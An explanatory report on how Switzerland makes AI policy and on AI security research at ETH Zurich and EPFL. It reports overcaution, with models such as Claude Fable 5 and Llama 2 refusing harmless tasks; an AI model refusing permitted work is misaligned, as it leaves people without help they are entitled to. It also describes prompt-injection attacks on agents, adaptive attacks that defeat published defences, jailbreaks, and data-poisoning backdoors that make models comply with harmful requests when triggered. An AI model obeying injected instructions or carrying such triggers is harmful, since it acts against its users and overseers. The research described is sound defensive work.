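# AI safety research and policy advocacy in Switzerland

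## How does Switzerland make AI policy, and who works on AI safety there?

AI safety research in Switzerland takes place mainly at the two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. A coalition government in Bern makes AI policy, and much of the world's AI diplomacy takes place at the international organisations in Geneva. Switzerland has no general law on AI, but in February 2025 the government decided to ratify a Council of Europe treaty on AI and adapt Swiss law to it. In June 2027 Switzerland will host the next of the world AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. It is unclear whether any of this will change how companies build the most capable AI systems, since nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese.

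### How a law comes about

Switzerland's government is the Federal Council, a body of seven ministers of equal rank whom parliament elects for four years. The presidency changes hands every year and involves little more than chairing meetings and some ceremonial duties, according to the foreign ministry's guide *The Federal Council* (FDFA, 2021). Four parties share the seats, and each minister also runs a department. The seven make decisions jointly, and all of them must then defend each decision in public, even those who argued against it. A campaigner who wins over one minister therefore still needs that minister to persuade colleagues from rival parties.

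Several departments share the work on AI, and the Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* lists six bodies with AI duties. The Federal Office of Justice drafts the AI bill. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), part of the department for environment, transport, energy and communications (DETEC), prepares voluntary measures such as industry codes. The foreign ministry's (FDFA) Directorate of International Law deals with international AI rules. The Chancellery, which is the government's staff office, sets the rules for civil servants' own use of AI. None of the six bodies is responsible for testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, which the AI Security Institute does in Britain.

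Bills usually start with the Federal Council, which sends out a preliminary draft for consultation so that cantons, parties, interest groups and NGOs can comment before parliament sees the bill. According to ch.ch, the official information site for citizens, the Federal Council then revises the draft and sends it to parliament with an explanatory report, and the two chambers pass it back and forth until they agree on one text. The chambers are the National Council and the Council of States. Most cantons hold two seats in the Council of States, and six "half-cantons" hold one each.

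Voters can still stop the law after that. Under Article 141 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation*, 50,000 voters or eight cantons can force a national vote by requesting one within 100 days of the law's publication. The same article covers treaties that need new federal legislation to take effect. The government is drafting an act to carry out the Council of Europe's treaty, so opponents could presumably challenge the ratification as well as the act.

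Few laws go to a referendum, but the possibility affects how officials write all of them. The OECD describes Swiss lawmaking as geared towards broad consensus for this reason. Consultations stay open online for at least 12 weeks, and a small think tank can submit comments alongside a canton or a business federation. Its comments may carry less weight, however, because most groups concerned with AI safety can't credibly threaten to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a referendum, as a large federation might.

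The cantons matter less for AI safety than their general power suggests. They run schools and policing (FDFA, *Federalism*, 2024), so they will decide much of how teachers and police officers use AI. But the Confederation is responsible for foreign policy and national security, which include most questions about the most capable models.

Parliament can also push the government to act, and its strongest ordinary tool for this is the motion. A motion instructs the Federal Council to submit a bill or take some other measure. Any member, party group or committee can file one. The rules in the parliamentary library's factsheet, the Services du Parlement's *Fiche d'information Motion* (2024), make it a slow instrument:

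1. The Federal Council recommends that parliament accept or reject the motion.
2. The chamber where the author filed it votes. A no kills the motion. So, for a motion from a single member or a party group, does a delay of more than two years.
3. The other chamber accepts, rejects or amends it. With narrow exceptions, the motion binds the government only once both chambers have agreed.
4. If the government has not carried it out after two years, it must report to parliament every year on progress. It may also ask parliament to drop the motion, with reasons.
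5. If both chambers refuse to drop it, the government has a year, or whatever deadline they set, to deliver. Should it miss that as well, the chambers either extend the deadline or give up.

A motion on severe AI risks is at an early stage of this procedure. In autumn 2026 Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, and 14 co-signatories asked the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. The Federal Council shares part of the concern but recommends rejecting the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament does not have to follow that recommendation. Timing may be the bigger obstacle, because the National Council does not take up a contested motion of this type in the session straight after the government's reply. A first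 vote is therefore unlikely before 2027, and the Council of States would also have to agree before the summit that June.

### Outside the EU, inside the Council of Europe

Switzerland belongs to neither the European Union nor the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to a few non-members. Swiss voters rejected EEA membership in 1992. Switzerland instead has access to the market through separate treaties for individual sectors. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) lists a free trade agreement from 1972, seven agreements from 1999 and nine more from 2004.

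One of these, the mutual recognition agreement, lets each side accept the other's checks on products in listed sectors. It works only while their technical rules stay equivalent, so it needs regular updates. Since May 2021 the EU has declined to update the part on medical devices until the two sides settle wider institutional questions. Swiss manufacturers learned from this how exposed they are when EU product law changes. The EU's 2024 AI Act is such a change, and Switzerland had no vote on it.

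A new package of agreements would make Switzerland's relationship with the EU more stable. The Federal Council sent it to parliament in March 2026, and it must also pass a national vote, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Government Pushes EU Deal as a 'Strategic Necessity'*. SECO cites a model by the research firm Ecoplan in which Swiss GDP in 2045 would be 4.9% lower if the 1999 agreements lapsed and Switzerland also lost its association with EU research programmes. SECO commissioned the study and the government wants the package, so the figure warrants some caution. Still, it helps explain why the government watches EU rules so closely.

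The Council of Europe is a different organisation from the EU. People mix the two up often enough that it maintains a page on the subject, the Council of Europe's *Do not get confused*. It has 46 member states to the EU's 27, sits in Strasbourg, and is home to the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that interprets it. (The *European* Council, to make matters worse, is an EU institution, where the leaders of the member states meet.)

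Switzerland has been a full member of the Council of Europe since 1963, and the current Secretary General, Alain Berset, is a former federal councillor. The organisation works mainly through conventions, which bind only the states that ratify them and which countries outside Europe can join. The AI Convention, adopted in May 2024, is one of them. Switzerland has ratified somewhat more than half of the 200 or so conventions, according to the FDFA's *Council of Europe* (2026). Switzerland helps negotiate a convention's text and then chooses whether to accept it, whereas an EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

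### What counts as AI safety

People use "AI safety" loosely, which causes confusion in Switzerland, so a fairly narrow definition is useful. Here the term covers three areas. The first is the security and robustness of models, meaning whether a system keeps working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail or has tampered with its training data. The second is alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. The third is policy on severe risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or AI that escapes human control.

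International scientific bodies now divide the field in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns about human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy to other assessments. The previous year's edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright. Switzerland has a nominee on the report's expert advisory panel, and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences was among the reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers the technical side of the field. Its research areas include defining what a system is for, building it securely, checking that it meets its specification, and assessing the risk that people lose control of it.

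Most Swiss official documents on AI focus on issues other than safety. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three aims for Swiss AI regulation: strengthening the country as a place for innovation, protecting fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and raising public trust. The planned act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Most of this concerns rights, and a typical case is a bank or an employer whose software treats some applicants unfairly. A safety researcher would ask whether the same software follows instructions that an applicant has hidden in a CV. Software can have either problem without the other.

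Albert Rösti, the minister who heads DETEC, speaks more often for the innovation agenda. Opening a UN technology conference in Geneva in July 2026, he focused on health care, disaster response and biodiversity, and argued that responsible innovation and technological progress reinforce each other (Rösti, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, 2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that he welcomed international governance of AI the same day, so long as it is "minimal".

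The agendas do overlap. Rules on supervision and risk assessment could be written to cover dangerous capabilities, and one of the two priorities that the Federal Council (2026) set for the Geneva summit is the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". But safe *use* depends mostly on the hospital or company that deploys a system, while alignment and most severe risks depend on the developer who trains it. The word "safe" in a Swiss policy paper is therefore, for now, weak evidence that anyone in Bern is working on frontier AI. In *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, the law firm Wenger Vieli finds that existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against systemic risks, meaning risks to whole societies or economies, though it thinks the government's approach leaves room to add some.

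### The main actors

- ETH Zurich trains and employs many of the country's researchers on attacks against machine-learning models. With EPFL it is also behind Apertus, the open language model that came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, for which Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* puts government funding at CHF 20 million until 2028.
- EPFL, its sister institute in Lausanne, works on robust machine learning and leads Meditron, a medical language model for use in hospitals.
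- OFCOM handles much of Swiss AI policy at home and abroad. Its vice-director Thomas Schneider formerly chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI, which drafted the AI Convention, and spoke for Switzerland as the next summit host in Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*.
- Pour Demain is a think tank that puts proposals on AI policy to Swiss and EU politicians.
- The Geneva institutions include the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that runs the AI for Good summit, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works on autonomous weapons; Fondation pour Genève (2026), a foundation that promotes the city, wants the 2027 summit to take up AI in warfare. A government paper by UVEK (2026), as DETEC is known in German, adds the standards organisations based there and credits Switzerland with a reputation as a constructive partner in digital diplomacy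 since 2003. That is the department's view of its own record.
- Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich, where they recruit from the same pool of researchers as the universities.
- Security policy institutes, among them the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, advise officials on AI and defence, and student and volunteer groups introduce newcomers to safety research.

### Timeline, 2019 to June 2027

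- 13 December 2019: the Federal Council asks the foreign ministry to study how international rules on AI come about. The result is EDA's *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationales Regelwerk* (EDA is the FDFA's German abbreviation).
- May 2024: the Council of Europe adopts the AI Convention.
- 12 February 2025: the government decides to ratify it and announces this in the Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025).
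- March 2025: Switzerland signs the convention, according to the Federal Council. Ratification still has to follow.
- 25 June 2025: the government declares its intention to host an AI summit, in the Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).
- September 2025: the Apertus team releases the model.
- 28 January 2026: the government confirms the summit plan in the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later, in New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin secures Geneva as the venue.
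- July 2026: Geneva hosts the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance.
- 12 August 2026: the government gives the summit the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appoints Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate in charge of overall coordination, while DETEC leads the preparatory work. It puts the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million.
- 28 October 2026: OFCOM publishes a survey of AI measures across the federal offices and a toolkit for voluntary codes, which Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) summarises.
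- Spring 2027: the consultation on the AI bill opens, some months later than the government first planned. With a minimum of 12 weeks for comments, officials will still be collecting or reading them when the summit begins.
- 21–22 June 2027: the Geneva AI Summit takes place, on the dates given in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

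## What has ETH Zurich found about the security of AI models?

Much of ETH Zurich's AI safety research concerns security and robustness, and two groups in its computer science department lead it. Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) became known for mathematical proofs that small changes to an input can't alter a neural network's answer. Florian Tramèr's Secure and Private AI Lab (SPY Lab) attacks language models and builds defences for them. The labs and their co-authors have found that such proofs work for small networks but not for language models, and that most published defences for language models fail once a determined attacker adapts to them. The most dependable protection so far is to limit what the software around a model can do, but this makes the system considerably less useful.

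### Proving that a small network is robust

Changes that no person would notice in a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Testing can find such pictures, but it can't show that none are left. Certification instead computes bounds on every value inside the network for a whole range of inputs at once. If the output bounds allow only one answer, no attacker who stays within that range can change the answer.

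The simplest method uses intervals. Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y, where a positive y means "stop sign":

- h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 2)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

At x = 2, the neurons give h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, so y = 3 and the network classifies the input as a stop sign. If an attacker can shift x by up to 0.5, x can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, which puts h₁ between 2 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. Given these ranges, y is at least 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and at most 4. Since y is always positive, the classification is certified.

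If the attacker can instead shift x by as much as 1, x ranges from 1 to 3. The bounds become 1 to 5 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂. These allow the output y to be anywhere from −1 to 5, so certification fails. The network is still safe, because y never drops below 1 in this range. The interval method combined the lowest h₁, which needs x = 1, with the highest h₂, which needs x = 3, even though x can't have both values at once.

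Much of the SRI Lab's work aimed to reduce this loss of information. One can record how each neuron depends on the input, instead of just two numbers per neuron. For x between 1 and 3, h₂ never rises above the straight line (x − 1)/2, and h₁ equals 2x − 1 exactly. The output is therefore at least (2x − 1) − (x − 1) = x, which is at least 1, so certification succeeds.

Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Vechev published a series of such methods in 2018 and 2019, and the lab collected them in a tool, the ETH Robustness Analyzer. Later work on verification still draws on ETH's methods. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) cites the early papers, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) cites PRIMA, a later ETH method that bounds several neurons together.

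None of this has scaled to large language models, partly because of their size. Each neuron that might or might not switch on loosens the bounds a little, and the effect grows from layer to layer. A language model also multiplies uncertain values by one another when it weighs the words in its input, which widens the bounds further. After dozens of layers, the bounds are usually too wide to rule anything out, and tighter methods require too much computation to run on billions of parameters.

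It is also hard to specify what a proof should show, and a bigger computer would not solve that. For images, the range of allowed changes is easy to state, since no pixel may change by more than a set amount. By contrast, an attacker can add a whole paragraph to a language model's input, and nobody has a formula for whether the model still did what the user wanted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point when it contrasts language models with the "clean definitions" of older image research. Even a small network can lose its guarantee when deployed, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the chip that runs the network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this problem.

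Andreas Krause's group at ETH uses bounds for another problem, how a machine can learn by trial and error without breaking anything. Its safe exploration methods fit a statistical model to the trials so far, estimate the plausible worst case for each untried setting, and try only settings whose worst case stays within a safety limit. Krause and colleagues have used these methods to tune the controllers of flying quadrotors. The safety guarantee assumes that similar settings produce similar results, which is reasonable for a drone but hard to defend for a language model with access to someone's bank account.

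### What models can infer from ordinary text

In its work on language models, the SRI Lab moved from mathematical proofs to empirical tests. It helped create COMPL-AI, a set of tests tied to the EU AI Act. Its best-known result on language models comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model can infer personal facts that a writer never meant to reveal. Earlier privacy research had mostly examined whether models repeat private passages from their training data. Inference is a wider problem because it can affect anyone whose writing someone pastes into a model.

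The team hand-labelled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments in total, for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. It then asked nine language models to infer these attributes from the comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. In one example, a commuter mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where that traffic manoeuvre is common. The models cost roughly a hundredth as much as human labellers and took roughly a 240th of the time.

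The 85% figure measures agreement with human labellers, because the researchers never asked the Reddit users themselves. The labellers could also see which forum a comment came from. They rated nearly three-quarters of the 1,184 labels as one or two on a five-point difficulty scale, and the team had picked forums where people tend to disclose personal details. An average internet user would probably be harder to profile. However, the models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable.

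Neither anonymisation tools nor the models' safety training did much to prevent profiling. Commercial anonymisation tools remove names and places but leave regional slang and other hints, from which the models could still infer location and age. Most of the models also answered the profiling requests without refusing, because developers had trained them to refuse offensive or dangerous content, not requests of this kind. The team told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before it published. The main finding is that a language model makes it cheap to profile a whole forum, although a skilled investigator could always have profiled one person from their posts.

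### Measuring how easily agents fall for hidden instructions

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account or a banking website. It receives its user's request and the contents of the emails it opens as one stream of text. Anyone who can add text to that stream can therefore try to give the agent instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Tramèr says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at telling instructions from data but remain "very, very far from being reliable".

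To measure the problem, researchers from both ETH labs worked with the Zurich company Invariant Labs to build AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has six authors, three of whom worked for ETH and the company at the same time. Invariant Labs' own *AgentDojo* (2024) presents the simulation as a joint product. The science and technology arm of Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, supported the lead author.

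AgentDojo has four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has made-up data and tools for reading or changing it. The first version contained 97 ordinary user tasks, such as counting the appointments on a given day, and 27 attacker goals, such as obtaining a security code. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for the travel agency and 144 for the bank.

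Three scores come out of a run:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the side.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Ordinary program code judges each case by checking the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. Many other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. A defence also has to do well on both usefulness and security, because an agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure but scores poorly on usefulness.

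In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones had trouble carrying out any instructions, including the attacker's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which Tramèr co-wrote, describes a larger version of AgentDojo with over 900 pairs of task and attack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues also built a version in which one agent assigns work to several others.

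| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeed in the multi-agent version, no added defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.7% | 2.1% |

The relation between capability and vulnerability has changed since 2024. Flash Lite is probably still too weak to carry out many of the attacks, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are strong and resist nearly all of them. (Fable 5 often refuses harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting looks like a security test, and this lowers its score on ordinary tasks.) But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark's attacks are public and fixed, and in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have broken into every frontier model tested.

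### Twelve defences, tested again

A defence can look much stronger than it is when tested only against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included Tramèr and members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. (In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around a model's rules.) Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team tailored attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

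Defences of every common type failed. Two that stress the user's instructions in the prompt let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The success rate against a model trained to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan text for attacks, three let through over 90% and the fourth 71%. Defences that rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker did no better. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

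These attackers had plenty of computing power and often got feedback on each attempt, so attacks on an ordinary AI office assistant would not succeed 95% of the time in the near future. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the evidence for these defences was their reported near-zero attack success rates, which did not hold up against these attackers. In the researchers' view, a test can never prove a defence robust, and the best evidence it can provide is that someone competent tried hard to break the defence and failed.

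Debenedetti and colleagues had expected part of this. They wrote in 2024 that AgentDojo should not be a fixed list of attacks, and they invited others to add stronger ones. They also found that one of the more effective defences was simple. Before reading anything untrusted, the agent chose the tools it would need and gave up the rest, which cut attack success to 7.5%. This defence can't help when the tools needed for the task could also be used for the attack, as in 17% of the cases. The SPY Lab's next project began with roughly this problem.

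### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a defence against prompt injection that Tramèr and Debenedetti built with researchers at Google DeepMind and published in March 2025. It is designed on the assumption that some injections will fool a model, and it limits the damage a fooled model can do. It uses two language models and a program called the interpreter, which runs the plan for each request and checks each step. The developer Simon Willison had proposed the split into two models in 2023. His *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows how the system handles a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

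1. The planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, has the address extracted from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the email. It tags the contents as untrusted, because anyone could have written them.
3. A quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools and can only hand back an email address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planner.
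4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, since it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter consults a security policy. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user to approve it.

If the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may well follow it, but the program has no step that forwards an inbox, and the quarantined model can't add one. A subtler attack doesn't change the program but replaces Bob's address with the attacker's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to catch this substitution.

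Researchers describe these as two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that outsiders can't add to the plan or rewrite it, and data-flow security means that they can't misuse the values that pass through it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states this idea mathematically: in a system with such labels, changing untrusted data can't change anything that counts as trusted. This is a much firmer basis for security than a low score on a benchmark, because it doesn't depend on which attacks someone tried. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke did not include CaMeL.

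### The cost in completed tasks

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that paid for researcher time and computing, writes that CaMeL could still handle most of its intended tasks. Other groups have measured larger drops in task completion. In the rerun by *SecureClaw* (2026), none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent on the same benchmark. *ATrust* (2026) reports a drop of 33.8 percentage points in tasks completed under attack.

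All three papers propose rival defences, so their authors had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. Its results depend heavily on preparation, because the planner has to write its program before it sees any tool output. It therefore needs to know in advance what that output will look like, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the missing descriptions. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, they found that CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, co-wrote that paper, so this estimate comes from a source more favourable to CaMeL.

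With a strong model and careful setup, CaMeL probably lowers the task completion rate by closer to 13 percentage points than 50. An office assistant would still fail about one more task in eight, which would make it hard to persuade people to use. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any security policies, whereas real users would have to write policies, keep them up to date and approve doubtful cases. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

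Some limitations are inherent in the design. If a user asks an agent to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests, the right steps depend on text that the planner must never see. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face this problem constantly. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, including Tramèr and another ETH researcher, had the planner write out every contingency beforehand. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Frontier models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. The approach also introduced a new weakness, because a misleading image or button could steer the agent into a branch that the plan allowed but that suited the attacker.

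The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that a group of agents can lose control-flow integrity even if CaMeL protects each one. One agent may copy untrusted text into its instructions to the next, which then treats that text as the user's instructions. This flaw had little effect in their tests, where attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with CaMeL and 12.9% without it. An extended version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced the rate to zero.

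### Who has taken up the idea

This work has influenced other researchers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field has converged on enforcing security outside the model, and names CaMeL as its first example. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Edinburgh, Oslo and the Norwegian defence research establishment, extends CaMeL to check a whole plan before the first step runs. That allows rules such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved", which CaMeL has no natural way to express because it checks one action at a time. *Trident* (2026), another proposal for securing agents, cites three papers from 2026 alone that Tramèr co-wrote.

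ETH's research reaches companies more directly than academic security work usually does. Invariant Labs shared staff with ETH while AgentDojo was being built. It also worked with ETH, IBM, Google and Microsoft on a guide to safer agent designs, which Willison recommends in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The guide advises building agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. Shumailov now works at a firm called AI Sequrity Company. None of this shows that a widely used assistant runs on CaMeL or anything close to it. Papers that cite CaMeL are evidence of interest, but agents complete fewer tasks with it, which gives product teams a reason to hold back.

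### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, before a model is in use. Someone plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, often only when a particular trigger phrase appears. Language models are exposed to this because they learn from text on the public web, where almost anyone can publish. ETH researchers have studied data poisoning for several years. In 2023 Javier Rando and Tramèr showed that an attacker could insert such a trigger through the human feedback that developers use to make models behave well.

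Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Rando was affiliated with both ETH and Anthropic, and co-authors came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and varied the number of poisoned documents. The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, because gibberish is harmless and easy to measure.

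The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1%, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length for that model.

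The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the team poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The resulting models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger's effect, at a rate that varied in ways the team could not explain.

The study contradicts the idea that scale alone dilutes the threat, which matters for anyone who trains on web text, including the team behind Apertus. It doesn't show that anyone can corrupt a frontier model with 250 web pages. The models in the study were small by current standards, and the experiments that trained models from scratch tested whether poisoned data could make them produce gibberish, not anything dangerous. Developers also filter their data and put models through a lot of further training.

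### Is security research also alignment research?

Nearly all of the two labs' work is open to the objection that keeping attackers out of a system does not align it. A robustness certificate guarantees that an answer stays the same, but the answer may be wrong. AgentDojo's attack score counts only harm that an attacker asked for. CaMeL assumes that its planning model is trustworthy, so a planner with bad aims of its own could write a harmful program and the interpreter would start to run it.

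The labs' papers contain only a partial reply, which has to be pieced together. CaMeL's policies apply to actions regardless of what led to them. Nikolaou and colleagues note that these policies can block some unsafe behaviour even when something has corrupted the model's plan. For example, a policy that forbids payments to unknown accounts blocks such a payment whether a hacker or the model itself came up with it. This resembles what alignment researchers call AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do if it turned out to be untrustworthy.

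The poisoning experiments are more relevant to alignment. They produce models that behave well in ordinary tests but badly when given a trigger that the researchers know. Researchers need such models to check whether a test can detect hidden bad behaviour. The lesson from the 12 broken defences arguably also applies to alignment, because a capable model that can tell when it is being tested resembles an attacker who has studied the defence.

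All of this work helps to contain or detect a misaligned model, but it doesn't improve the model's goals. CaMeL's design also shows a limit of containment. Each policy must be written in advance, so it can stop only the harms that the person writing it thought of. An agent that did damage entirely through permitted actions would pass every check.

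## What does EPFL add to research on robust and safe AI?

EPFL is best known in AI safety for public tests of how easily an attacker can fool an image classifier, persuade a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or get an agent to do harm. Nicolas Flammarion's Theory of Machine Learning group, its alumni and their partners elsewhere built these tests. AI companies have used some of them. One of the tests' main creators has since left Switzerland. Another EPFL group, under Rachid Guerraoui, studies how to train a model when some participants send false data. In 2022 its members argued that nobody can make very large models both accurate and secure, but this argument has had little visible effect on how companies train their models.

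### A common test for image classifiers

By 2020 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, slightly altered images that make a classifier give a wrong answer. It was often unclear which defences worked, because each team chose its own test attacks and a weak attack makes any defence look good. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same attacks. The team came from Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL. Its EPFL members included Edoardo Debenedetti, who later led the AgentDojo project at ETH.

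The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures a model labels correctly however an attacker alters them within a set limit. The main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Nobody can try every alteration, so RobustBench runs four attack programs in turn, each on the pictures the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. The score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model mislabel more pictures.

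Certification, which ETH's SRI Lab worked on, gives a lower limit on robustness instead. For one small network on the leaderboard, the two limits are nearly the same. A proof covers 32.24% of the pictures, and the network withstands the attacks on 32.64%. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

RobustBench excludes some types of defence, such as classifiers that answer partly at random, because these often hinder the standard attacks without making the model more robust. It also invites outsiders to attack the listed models with their own methods, and shows the lower score if they succeed. One model lost first place after such an attack lowered its score from 75.28% to 73.10%. Some defences from papers at major conferences score below 1%.

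In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for a well-known method from 2018 and zero for an ordinary model. The newest entries date from 2024, probably because many researchers, including Flammarion's group, had turned to language models.

The ranking does not directly measure how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate in the main CIFAR-10 ranking and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Many comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one, but the gap remains when Bunzel excludes them.

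### Measuring refusals

Research on jailbreaks soon had the same problem. Teams counted successes differently, and many kept their prompts secret, so others could not repeat their experiments. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH, EPFL and Sony AI agreed on a standard benchmark, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024). It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories and pairs each request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about which businesses have misused donations. The harmless requests reveal models that refuse too much. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them.

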